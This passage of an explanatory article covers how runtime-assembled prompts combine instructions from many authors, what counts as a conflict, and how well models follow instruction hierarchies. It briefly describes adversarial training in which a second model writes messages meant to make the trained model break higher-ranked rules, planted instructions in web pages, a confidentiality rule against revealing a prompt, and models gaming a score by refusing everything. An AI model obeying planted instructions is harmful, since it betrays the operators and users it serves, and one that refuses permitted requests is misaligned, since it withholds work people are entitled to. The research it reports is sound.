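# How Language Models Resolve Conflicts Between Instructions Assembled at Runtime from Many Sources

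## How a prompt is put together from many sources

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. In the simplest case one person types the whole prompt, but this is rare in commercial products. A support or coding assistant runs inside other software, which collects pieces of instruction text from several places for every request and joins them before the model receives them. One piece may come from the company that built the product, another from the customer who bought it, and others from a policy database or from the engineer who connected a payment system. Each piece is a *fragment*, and the full text that reaches the model for one request is the *composed prompt*.

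The people who write the fragments mostly act in good faith, but most have never read each other's text, so their instructions can contradict one another even without an attacker. The model still has to produce an answer, and how it can handle a contradiction depends partly on what the composed prompt shows about where each instruction came from.

### Messages and roles

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a valid input as a conversation, meaning a list of messages. Every message has a *role*, a label for the kind of source it came from. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. User messages come from the person typing, though the role is also a catch-all for data the model should have. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold whatever a program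 returned, such as the result of a database lookup. The application sets these labels, not the model. OpenAI bases a message's authority on its role, an arrangement researchers call an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, but the changes they describe do not concern roles.

Outside OpenAI's scheme, "system prompt" usually means the standing instructions that an application's operator writes, which OpenAI would class as a developer message.

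Before the model processes the list, software turns it into a single sequence of tokens, which are units about the size of a word or part of a word. OpenAI gives a complete example on its page about harmony, the format its open-weight gpt-oss models use. The sequence begins with a marker for a system message, followed by a sentence on the model's identity, a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a setting for reasoning effort. The developer message has its own marker, then an instruction to always respond in riddles, then descriptions of two tools. The next message is a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

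The riddle instruction and the tool descriptions in that example share one role. In a real product, two people may well have written them, but the role label would not show this because one role can cover text from several authors.

Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request to Claude, the company's model, includes tools, the interface builds a new system prompt around the developer's own. The new prompt opens with a sentence about tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration.

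### The assembly, step by step

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A software vendor sells a support assistant to many shops. Each shop is a *tenant*, one customer organisation among several that share the application, each with its own settings. At one of these shops, a customer asks on the twentieth day after buying a kettle to have the money back. The composed prompt for that request contains these four fragments:

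| Fragment | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The vendor's product team | "never issue a refund without a supervisor's approval" |
| Tenant setting | The shop's support manager | Allow refunds within 30 days |
| Retrieved policy, newer than the setting | The shop's legal department | Allow refunds within 14 days |
| Tool description | The engineer who connected the payment system | "call issue_refund whenever a customer asks for money back" |

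Each line made sense to its author, and none of the authors has seen all four together.

Assembly starts from a template, a reusable text with gaps to fill or sections to switch on and off. Some templates barely change from one request to the next. The production system in the *MARS Technical Report* (2026) has a system message that defines the agent's role, the layout of its input and the limits on its actions. A user message supplies the profile, behaviour records, search context and long-term memory for each request. In such a system, much of the text under the user role was not typed by any user.

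Other templates are collections of separate sections that software selects and joins. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, whose PromptComposer does this at start-up. It tests a condition for every section and discards the sections whose condition fails. It then sorts the rest by a priority number, loads their text and joins them. The priority number determines a section's position in the prompt, not which section should take precedence in a conflict. The agent's thinking mode gets a shorter prompt without the guidance on using tools. Tool names are kept in a separate registry, so a single sentence of the finished prompt can draw on two files.

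Large organisations split the work further. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes an enterprise chatbot design in which a registry supplies the chosen version of a prompt, a compiler uses it to build the model's input, and a gateway sends the request. The vendor's staff control all three components, and the template changes when they publish a new version.

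Tenant settings come next, and the tenant's staff can change them at any time. According to the help pages for Fin, Intercom's support agent, each workspace can hold up to 1,000 pieces of plain-language guidance of up to 2,500 characters each, or 2.5 million characters in all. Fin selects the pieces that look relevant on every turn. Staff can restrict a piece to certain customers or to office hours, and placeholders for a customer's name or company fill in automatically. Fin may therefore get different rules for two customers who ask the same question, or for one customer who writes just before closing time and again just after.

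Fin also lets staff write procedures, instructions for handling a particular kind of case. If a workspace turns on guidance inside a procedure, Fin combines the two without overriding either, and staff should check for conflicts themselves, according to the help pages. In one example there, Fin can leave a required disclaimer out of the start of a reply when the procedure gives example wording for that opening and a general style rule is to respond to the customer's situation first.

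*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), a paper on controlling which tools an agent may use, points out that restrictions in a prompt work only if the software generates the correct system prompt for each agent on each request. The paper calls this "a fragile dependency on runtime prompt assembly" and favors enforcing such limits outside the model.

Then the software searches a store of documents for passages related to the customer's question and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The writers of these documents may have had only human readers in mind. When the shop's legal department edits its returns policy, the assistant's prompt changes too, without a new software release and perhaps without the support manager knowing. This step is hard to control. Fin's users, for example, can write guidance against using a particular article, but Fin may still use it if it is the best match. Removing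 the article from the sources Fin can search is more dependable.

Tool descriptions describe the programs a model can call. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering what it does and when the model should and should not use it. A description that follows this advice is partly an instruction. It is usually written by whoever built the connection, whose concern was making the tool work. In the refund example, the engineer wanted the model to find the refund function reliably, and someone else was responsible for the rule about supervisors.

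Agents that work on a user's files add two more kinds of fragment. A memory file is a document of standing notes that the software loads at the start of every session. A *skill* is an instruction file that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes how skills load in stages. At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. If the model matches a task to a description, it reads the body of the file, which should stay under about 500 lines. It reads any accompanying reference documents only when the body points to them and the task needs them. The software loads memory files every time, but the model usually chooses which skills to load, so the same task can produce different prompts on different runs.

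The parts of a prompt can have different authors. According to *SkillCODER* (2026), the operator of a service writes and maintains its system prompt, whereas people increasingly share skills and sell them on marketplaces as standalone products. Some memory files have no human author. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes from earlier sessions and loads them into later ones.

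Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives a feel for the proportions, with illustrative token counts for one Claude Code session. Before the user types anything, the session has loaded:

- 4,200 tokens of system prompt
- 680 of the model's own notes
- 280 about the computer it runs on
- 120 of tool names
- 450 of skill descriptions
- 320 of the user's general preferences
- 1,800 of project instructions

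That makes 7,850 tokens, none of which appear on the user's screen. The user's request to fix a login bug is 45 tokens long. More instructions load while the agent works. When it opens a file in a folder that has its own rule, that rule loads, and the user sees a one-line notice with the rule's name but not its content.

The conversation itself comes last and grows with every exchange. When the model calls a tool, the application appends the result as a new message and runs the model again on the longer text, so a single customer question can produce several prompts. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, and an earlier instruction may survive only as a paraphrase. According to Anthropic, the project's main instruction file then reloads in full, while rules that arrived with particular files are summarized with everything else. Skills also reload,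 but the software cuts off the end of long ones and drops the oldest when space runs out.

### Why nobody reads the result

The shop's manager can open the settings page, and an engineer at the vendor can open the template, but neither page shows the full prompt. The software assembles it when a request arrives, and the next request may produce a different one. There are too many possible versions to read in advance, since ten optional sections, each either present or absent, allow 1,024 different prompts even before counting tenant settings and retrieved passages.

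The parties involved often cannot read the whole prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe a supply chain in which the model's provider writes a base layer of instructions, and companies and outside developers then append their own without seeing what the others added. They conclude that, depending on the chain, no single party is well placed to know the complete set. OpenAI says that on its own platform, developers may be unaware that system messages exist, and users may be unaware of both system and developer messages. Some of this concealment is deliberate. Neumann and colleagues cite a sample prompt from Microsoft's Azure service that tells the model that its rules are confidential and that it should decline requests to reveal them.

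### What 407 system prompts contain

Outsiders therefore see commercial prompts mostly through leaks. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four community collections of these prompts into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 after removing near-duplicates. They split each prompt into blocks of roughly a paragraph and used a simple program to sort the blocks by function, based on the words in them.

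About 58% of the classified words were about tools and protocols, 12% about formatting and style, and only 5% about safety policy. For coding agents and autonomous agents, the tool share exceeded 80%. The pattern held for the most forceful lines, those with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL. Of 4,725 such lines, 639 were about tool use and 56 about harmful content. If these proportions are roughly right, a dispute over when to call a refund function is closer to what prompts usually contain than a dispute over ethics.

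The researchers could compare leaked prompts with the versions Anthropic publishes for five Claude models. The published prompts average 3,080 words, while the leaked ones average 20,215, about 6.6 times as many. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file reproduces most of the published text word for word, and most of the remaining text is about tools. The comparison covers only Anthropic because the collections held no similar archive from any other vendor.

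Patsakis and his co-authors also searched each file for conflicting language. Of the 407 files, 286 contain both wording that calls for concise answers and wording that calls for long or thorough ones. In 116 files, there is both a ban on lists and a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 files contain language both for and against asking the user clarifying questions.

Patsakis and colleagues advise treating these figures as rough estimates. Only 31 of the files are official publications. The rest are leaks or reconstructions that may be incomplete or altered, and nobody can check them against the originals. The sorting program categorized 35 of 48 test blocks (73%) correctly, but only four out of six for the tool category, which is behind the headline figure. The search for opposing language matches keywords anywhere in a file, and the researchers state that a match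 does not prove a contradiction. For example, a prompt can call for a short answer to a simple question and a thorough answer to a hard one, and a model can follow both instructions. Some coding agents' prompts do contain real contradictions, but a keyword search cannot distinguish them from compatible instructions like these.

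## What counts as a conflict between instructions

Instructions *conflict* for a request if no single output can satisfy all of them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle contradictory demands, defines conflicting constraints in almost the same way, as requirements that a model cannot satisfy simultaneously. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, rules out a conflict if one possible output meets every constraint, however tight the word limit. A demand for one sentence conflicts with a demand for three paragraphs because no text can meet both. A keyword search can find opposing words in a prompt, but identifying a conflict requires considering what the model could write in reply.

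We can also define a conflict using sets. For a request *r*, let S₁(*r*) be the set of outputs that satisfy the first instruction, S₂(*r*) the set of outputs that satisfy the second, and so on. The instructions conflict for *r* when no output belongs to all of these sets.

Comparing instructions two at a time can miss conflicts. Suppose a shop limits replies to 50 words, its lawyers require a 30-word notice, and the template requires a 30-word quotation from the returns policy. A reply can follow any two of these instructions but not all three, because the notice and the quotation together take 60 words.

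### Why the request matters

In the refund example, the shop's support manager set a 30-day window and its legal department set a 14-day one. If each rule requires granting refunds inside its window and refusing them afterwards, both require a refund on day 10 and a refusal on day 40. They conflict from day 15 to day 30, which includes day 20, when the customer with the kettle asks, because the 30-day rule requires a refund and the 14-day rule requires a refusal.

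Software engineers have a formal account of rules that clash only in some circumstances. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, describe a tool for repairing contradictory software requirements, and one of their examples is the controller of a pump in a mine. One requirement turns the pump off when there is methane, because the pump could set off an explosion. Another turns it on when the water is high, because the mine could flood. The two are consistent until high water and methane occur together, which Carvalho and colleagues call a boundary condition. Their definition has three parts:

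- When the condition holds, the requirements and the known facts about the mine contradict each other.
- Dropping any one of the requirements removes the contradiction.
- The condition is more than a restatement that the requirements fail to hold together.

For the two refund rules, the boundary condition is a request between day 15 and day 30. The second part of the definition excludes unrelated instructions. A rule about greetings, for example, is not part of the refund conflict, because the refund rules would still conflict without it.

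"Request" here must include everything the model knows about the case, including the purchase date and the state of the order. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through the screen, separates faults in the instruction itself from faults that appear only on screen. "Click the Outlook icon, but do not touch the screen" contradicts itself. An instruction to select the item priced under $500 looks fine until the agent sees that the only item costs $842.03. Here the facts make a single instruction impossible to follow, which is different from having two instructions that can't both be followed.

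A check that compares only the texts of the two refund rules will report a conflict for the customer on day 10 when there is none. Such a check can also miss conflicts. The vendor's line about a supervisor's approval and the engineer's line about the refund function contain no opposing terms, and they conflict only when a customer asks for a refund that no supervisor has approved.

How much a conflict matters in practice depends on how many requests it affects. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) covers rules that route requests according to what a classifier detects in them. It classes two rules as being in "probable conflict" when the conditions of both hold for a non-trivial share of real inputs. In the refund example, that share is the proportion of refund requests that arrive between day 15 and day 30, which the shop could find in its own records.

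### Deadlines, permissions and exceptions

Police departments also work from rules that many people have edited over many years. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system, on trial at one US department, that compares sections of written policy and labels each pair as conflicting, redundant, merely similar or different. Two sections conflict only if the same officer in the same situation could not comply with both, and one version of the system requires the labelling model to name a concrete scenario where this happens. In one example, the first section requires a commander's prior approval to spend more than $500 on evidence supplies, and the second lets a supervisor alone authorize up to $1,000. The scenario is a $750 purchase, since the sections would not conflict over a $300 one.

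Baker and colleagues also count two rules as conflicting if someone could obey one and still break the other. By that test, a rule that makes use-of-force reports due within 24 hours conflicts with a free-standing rule that makes them due within 72, because an officer who files after 48 hours meets the second deadline but misses the first. The two rules do not conflict under the definition used here, because an officer who files within 24 hours meets both. The wider test suits people who maintain a policy library, since one of the two deadlines is probably a mistake. A model that has to act now can satisfy both deadlines by keeping the earlier one, whereas on day 20 no cautious choice satisfies both refund rules.

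The two refund rules conflict only if "allow" means "grant on request", the meaning used in the refund example. If the manager's setting merely permits refunds up to day 30, the model can refuse one on day 20 without breaking either rule.

International lawyers have argued for decades over what counts as a conflict between norms. *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* (Yip, 2024) explains that the strict definition covers only norms that nobody can comply with together, while a broader one also covers a permission to do what another norm prohibits. Most scholars favor the broader definition. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues that under the strict definition, lawyers cannot ask whether a permission should prevail because it is the later or more specific norm. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian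 Perspective* (2017) reports a similar complaint by the legal theorist Hill. The strict definition is easier to apply to a model's output, but it finds no conflict between an instruction that permits refunds and one that prohibits them. A model that never grants a refund complies with both, though the manager who wrote the permission presumably wanted some customers to get their money.

Baker and colleagues do not count a written exception to a general rule as a conflict. In their example, one passage requires officers to handcuff all prisoners during transport, and another forbids handcuffing juveniles aged 12 and under unless they pose a threat. If both passages are taken literally, an officer transporting a calm ten-year-old cannot obey both, and the second passage never mentions the first. Readers treat the second passage as an exception because they assume that one authority wrote both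 and meant them to fit together. Baker and colleagues instruct the model to assume the same about passages from the same document. There is less reason to assume this about fragments written by four authors who have not read each other's work.

Neither refund rule is an exception to the other, also because an exception covers only some of the cases its rule covers. The order to refuse covers everything after day 14, and the order to refund covers everything up to day 30. They overlap, but each also covers days that the other doesn't.

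Even criteria this detailed are hard to apply. Baker and colleagues built a benchmark of 302 pairs of sections from the department's own policies, 26 of them conflicts. When the system received both sections of a pair, it correctly labelled 23 of the 26 conflicts but also flagged 34 pairs that the benchmark labels as non-conflicts. Language models assigned the benchmark's labels and people checked only the disputed ones, so some of the 34 may be arguable.

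When the system had to find the matching section itself, it caught 16 of the 26. In one hard-to-find pair, one rule bars narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. These rules conflict when a narcotics officer takes an extra-duty job, but a similarity search ranks neither rule among the other's 20 closest matches.

### Instructions that are hard to combine

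Two instructions are in *tension* when following one makes it harder to follow the other, but a single output can still satisfy both. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls this a soft conflict and gives the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. The paper measures it by asking a model several times to follow both instructions and counting the responses that break at least one. The score for a longer list is the sum of the counts for all pairs, divided by the number of instructions.

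The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and prompts with higher scores had lower compliance rates. Nearly all of that rise comes from the larger number of pairs, since the average pair was no harder. The score also depends on the model, because one that writes better would lower it, but no model can satisfy instructions that truly conflict. Any broken instruction counts, so one that is difficult on its own also raises the score.

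Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether two instructions conflict or are only in tension. He et al. asked annotators to revise pairs such as a limit of 150–200 words and a demand for a "brief" email, because "brief" sets no clear limit. The two instructions conflict if "brief" means under 100 words, but not if the reader interprets it more loosely.

Some instructions are compatible only if the writer arranges the output carefully. A shop might want the case number on the first line and a greeting at the top of the reply. Putting the greeting on the second line satisfies both, but opening with "Dear customer" breaks the rule about the case number. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) calls such rules entangled, to distinguish them from contradictory, shared and exclusive ones. Even careful readers can misjudge entangled pairs. A co-author who had not seen the labels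 identified 8 of 16, called 4 contradictory and missed 4.

### Ambiguous, outdated and duplicated rules

A single ambiguous instruction is not a conflict, which requires at least two instructions. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a test built on Amazon's return policy, defines a policy statement as ambiguous if it permits more than one valid interpretation depending on context. Amazon accepts most returns within 30 days of delivery if the item is in "original or unused condition", but the policy does not define that phrase, so a kettle that someone has boiled once might or might not qualify. Other clauses omit the consequence of breaking them, or list several conditions without making clear whether failing one rules out the return or only reduces the refund. A task is ambiguous if at least two outcomes are defensible, which means that it has no uniquely correct outcome.

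Borkakoty and colleagues wrote 40 return requests whose outcomes depend on such clauses, paired each with ten simulated customers, and gave the resulting 400 cases to four models. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Differences in interpretation do not explain all of this disagreement. When the researchers repeated a sample of cases, two runs by the same model matched between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model, and the simulated customer's replies also varied. For ten of the tasks, two human annotators who saw only the task and the policies disagreed about as strongly as the models over which outcomes were plausible. Giving the models a definite rule for each ambiguous point modestly raised their average score for policy adherence, by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

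Whether two instructions conflict can depend on how an ambiguous one is interpreted. Suppose the kettle arrived a week after the customer bought it. Twenty days after the purchase, only 13 days have passed since delivery. If the legal department counts from delivery, both rules require a refund.

An outdated rule is one that its author, or someone above the author, has replaced or would withdraw if asked. It can be wrong without contradicting another instruction, as when the only line on where to send customers names a branch that has since closed. If the legal department wrote the 14-day policy to replace the manager's setting, the setting is outdated and someone should delete it. The composed prompt contains the same two lines whether or not the legal department intended that replacement.

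Duplicate instructions are harmless until someone edits one of them. Baker and colleagues call two sections redundant if deleting one would lose no requirement, and 33 of the 57 redundant pairs in their benchmark were identical character for character. Keeping a single copy means each later edit is made only once, so the wording can't diverge. "Reply within one business day" and "answer by the end of the next working day" look like the same rule, but if the shop works on Saturdays, a message sent on Friday may have two deadlines. These rules don't conflict, because meeting the earlier deadline satisfies both. But two copies of a refund rule would conflict if someone changed only one of them from 30 days to 14.

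### Text or intention

The wording of an instruction often covers more cases than its writer had in mind. The engineer's line was about which function to call, and probably not about who deserves a refund. The vendor's product team may have been thinking only of large refunds when it required a supervisor's approval. If both lines are read this narrowly, they don't conflict, because the assistant can get approval if the refund is large and then call the function.

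*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) builds this difference into a formal logic that separates what a person said from the norm that person holds. If a woman tells her brother not to help her cook, and weeks later tells him to help her cook the vegetables, the system infers that she has made an exception, not that she holds contradictory views. This inference is reasonable because one person made both statements, whereas a new policy from the legal department is no evidence that the support manager's views have changed.

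Yip argues that whether norms conflict depends on their context rather than their text. The law of armed conflict requires an occupying power to restore public order, which can involve force, while the law on resorting to war may prohibit that force. The two conflict under the strict definition, but lawyers rarely treat them that way. Yip argues that people experience norms as conflicting only when, given the context, they should not apply together with equal weight.

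For composed prompts, it is better to define a conflict by the text than by what the writers intended, provided that each line is read sensibly and not as literally as possible. The model has the text but cannot ask the writers what they meant, and a tester can check an output against the text. A check on the text will sometimes report a conflict that the two writers could quickly clear up by talking. Their intentions matter more for deciding which instruction the model should have followed.

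### What a correct resolution would be

Conflicting instructions don't determine which one should prevail. For the mine pump, Carvalho and colleagues cite two repairs that engineers worked out by hand. One runs the pump at high water only if there is no methane. The other turns the pump off for methane only if the water is not high. Both remove the contradiction, but when the water is high and methane is present, the first keeps the pump off and the second runs it. Nothing in the original requirements favors either repair, so somebody has to judge whether an explosion or a flood would be worse.

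The shop is in the same position on day 20. Olson and colleagues list three common rules of thumb for such cases: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Neither refund rule is more specific, but the legal policy is more recent. The higher authority could be the support manager or the legal department, depending on how the shop is run, which isn't specified in the prompt. If nobody has stated a priority rule and nobody knows what the instructions' writers wanted, there may be no correct answer. A benchmark that marks one outcome as right in such a case measures agreement with the benchmark's writers.

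Some outputs are still wrong when instructions conflict. For example, refunding half the price on day 20 breaks both rules. Instructions outside the conflict still apply, and parts of the conflicting instructions can too. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) discusses two norms that require payment, one in cash and the other by card. The norms conflict over the method of payment, but a person who pays nothing has followed neither.

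Because there is no right answer, Borkakoty and colleagues score how well the policy supports a model's decision instead of comparing the decision with a fixed outcome. Such judgments are hard to make consistently. When people rated a sample of conversations on this and other five-point scales, pairs of raters gave the same score only 23% of the time, but scores within one point 72% of the time.

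## Rank between sources, and how far models respect it

When instructions from different sources conflict, the usual basis for choosing between them is *rank*, meaning how much authority one source has over another. An *instruction hierarchy* sets the ranks in advance, usually by role, and the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranked source.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a math tutor. The developer message asks the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user wants only the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Developers outrank users, so the model should help the user factor the equation without revealing the answer.

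### What the hierarchy requires

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version as having three ranks, with system messages at the top, user messages below them and tool outputs at the bottom. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. The hierarchy's main purpose was security. If a user tries to talk a model out of a safety rule, or someone hides an instruction in a web page for the model to find, the hostile text ranks below the rule it attacks. Guo and colleagues note that lower-ranked sources can also contradict higher ones inadvertently.

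They define the hierarchy with sets of responses, much like the definition of a conflict in the previous section. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order from highest to lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

A lower-ranked source's instructions still apply unless they contradict those of a higher-ranked source. In the tutor example, the developer message allows only replies that help without revealing the answer, so the model ignores the user's demand for the answer. If the user had asked for a reply in French, the tutor would have to comply, because it can help in French without revealing the answer.

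OpenAI's Model Spec also assigns levels to the company's own rules. Some are root-level rules, while others are defaults that developers or users may override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the resulting chain of command is meant to cover the Model Spec itself and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, summarizes the rule for two instructions at the same level: explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones. OpenAI's list of changes for the August 2026 version does not mention this rule. Guo and colleagues also give priority to later instructions in a prompt they wrote for a model that checks other models' responses. Favoring the later instruction suits a conversation, since a user who asks for English and then for French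 has probably changed their mind.

### How models learn to follow it

Role markers have little effect on a model until it is trained to use them. Wallace and colleagues generated artificial conflicts between instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prefer the higher-ranked one. Zeng (2025) reports in *Who is In Charge?* that this training made the model better at following the hierarchy and resisting planted instructions.

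IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of training tasks for the same purpose. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, such as an order to include the word "kiwi", an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys the instruction. During training, another model fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests whether the draft makes the model being trained break the rule, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the finished prompt several times, the program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

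Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that a failure would reflect the wrong choice of instruction rather than a lack of skill. They graded answers with programs because a model acting as judge can be fooled. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the system message describes as not confidential, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. When they left these requests out, the trained model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

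The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal tests with longer conversations, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system and user instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user instructions. It stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer instructions. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. However, the model's win rate in chat against the older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

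The score that did not change was for conflicts between the provider and the developer, the two sources most likely to disagree in good faith. However, the test conversations came from people trying to make earlier models misbehave, and the second model was trying to do the same in training. The results are therefore strong evidence that training helps against attacks, but weaker evidence about honest disagreements.

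Training sets can also miss whole types of conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, which state what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how to do it. "Summarize this paper" is a goal and "in exactly 3 bullets" is a constraint. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in NVIDIA's HieraSuite, so they wrote 9,544 examples. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags.

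The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the correct response over the reverse one. They measured conflict resistance, a model's score on a task with a conflicting instruction divided by its score on the same task without one. On four benchmarks of other kinds of conflict, average conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite improved results by 18.0 and 10.5 points over using that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison.

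Chen and colleagues explain that this training teaches a model to treat the higher-ranked message as a function and the lower-ranked one as data for that function to process. This is a sensible way to handle planted text, but it is less clearly right for lower-ranked instructions from a colleague, most of which the model should still follow.

### Formatting rules and a CEO's opinion

In *Control Illusion*, first released in 2025, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether message roles set priority when the conflict is as simple as possible. They took 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of incompatible rules that a program can check. In one pair, one rule requires at least ten sentences and the other requires fewer than five. The other five pairs concern language, capital letters, word count, keyword use, and keyword frequency. They put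 one rule in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped the two rules, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

The six models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Given a single rule, they followed it between 80% and 91% of the time. Given two conflicting rules, they followed only the system message's rule in 6.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 47.0% (GPT-4o) of responses. Telling the model that it "must always follow" the system's rule raised the rate to 63.8% for GPT-4o but only to 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Longer and more natural prompts changed these rates but did not make any model reliable.

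The content of the rules mattered a great deal. All six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, to write more sentences rather than fewer, and to avoid keywords rather than use them, regardless of which role gave which instruction. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on four of the six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, where its improvement was inconsistent.

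In a second experiment, they put both rules in the user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. One rule came from a CEO and the other from an intern, or one came from the journal *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or 90% of surveyed experts endorsed one and a minority endorsed the other. The table shows how often three models followed the rule from the higher-ranking source, counting only responses that obeyed exactly one of the two rules.

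| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that such social cues influence models more than roles do, perhaps because training text often mentions CEOs and experts but contains few system messages. A model that ignored the attributions would score about 50% in the last three columns, because the researchers swapped both the order of the rules and their attributions. Only the appeal to a majority worked on all three models. GPT-4o mini clearly responded to all three cues, but Qwen barely responded to the CEO, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO.

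The first column is harder to interpret because the system's rule always came first and the user's rule came later, in the same message as the task. A model that ignored roles but favored later text would also score well below 50%. Geng and colleagues report that order had little influence in the experiment with social cues, but it could still have mattered when the rules were in separate messages.

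### Why the experiment needs a same-channel control

If a model follows the system message in 60% of conflicts, the cause may be the content and order of the instructions rather than respect for the hierarchy. Moving the system's instruction into the user message, just before the user's own, tests this. If the model still follows it 60% of the time, the role made no difference. If the figure drops to 15%, placing the instruction in the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points.

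Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML conference, made this comparison for eight models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, or starting with "Hello" or with "Greetings". Each model received every pair under four conditions:

- one instruction in the system message and only the task in the user message
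- one instruction in the user message, with no system message
- the two instructions in separate messages, in conflict
- both instructions in the user message, which is the same-channel control

The researchers swapped the two instructions' places and combined five wordings of the system message with five wordings of the user message when the instructions conflicted. With 50 tasks, this came to 114,800 prompts per model. Each model followed a lone instruction at least 94% of the time, so the instructions were not difficult. When they conflicted, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

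Subtracting the control from the result for plainly worded conflicts gives the effect of the system message:

| Model | Effect of placing the instruction in the system message |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

For the first three models, putting an instruction in the system message gave it more authority. For Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B, it made almost no difference. In Gemma-3-27B's case, this is because the prompt format has no separate system role and the software pastes system text into the user's turn. For the last three models, an instruction was *less* likely to prevail in the system message than at the start of the user message.

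The control does not isolate authority completely, because moving an instruction into the system message also separates it from the task, and a model might neglect it for that reason. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size, but size alone does not produce respect for the hierarchy, since Llama-3.3-70B is larger than any of the Gemma models and has one of the most negative results.

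### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work for the security company HiddenLayer, and many of their tests imitate attacks. The benchmark follows IHEval, a 2025 test that covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, with both compatible and conflicting instructions. IHEval supplies the tool calls and their results in advance, but some IH-Benchmark scenarios let the model choose which tools to call.

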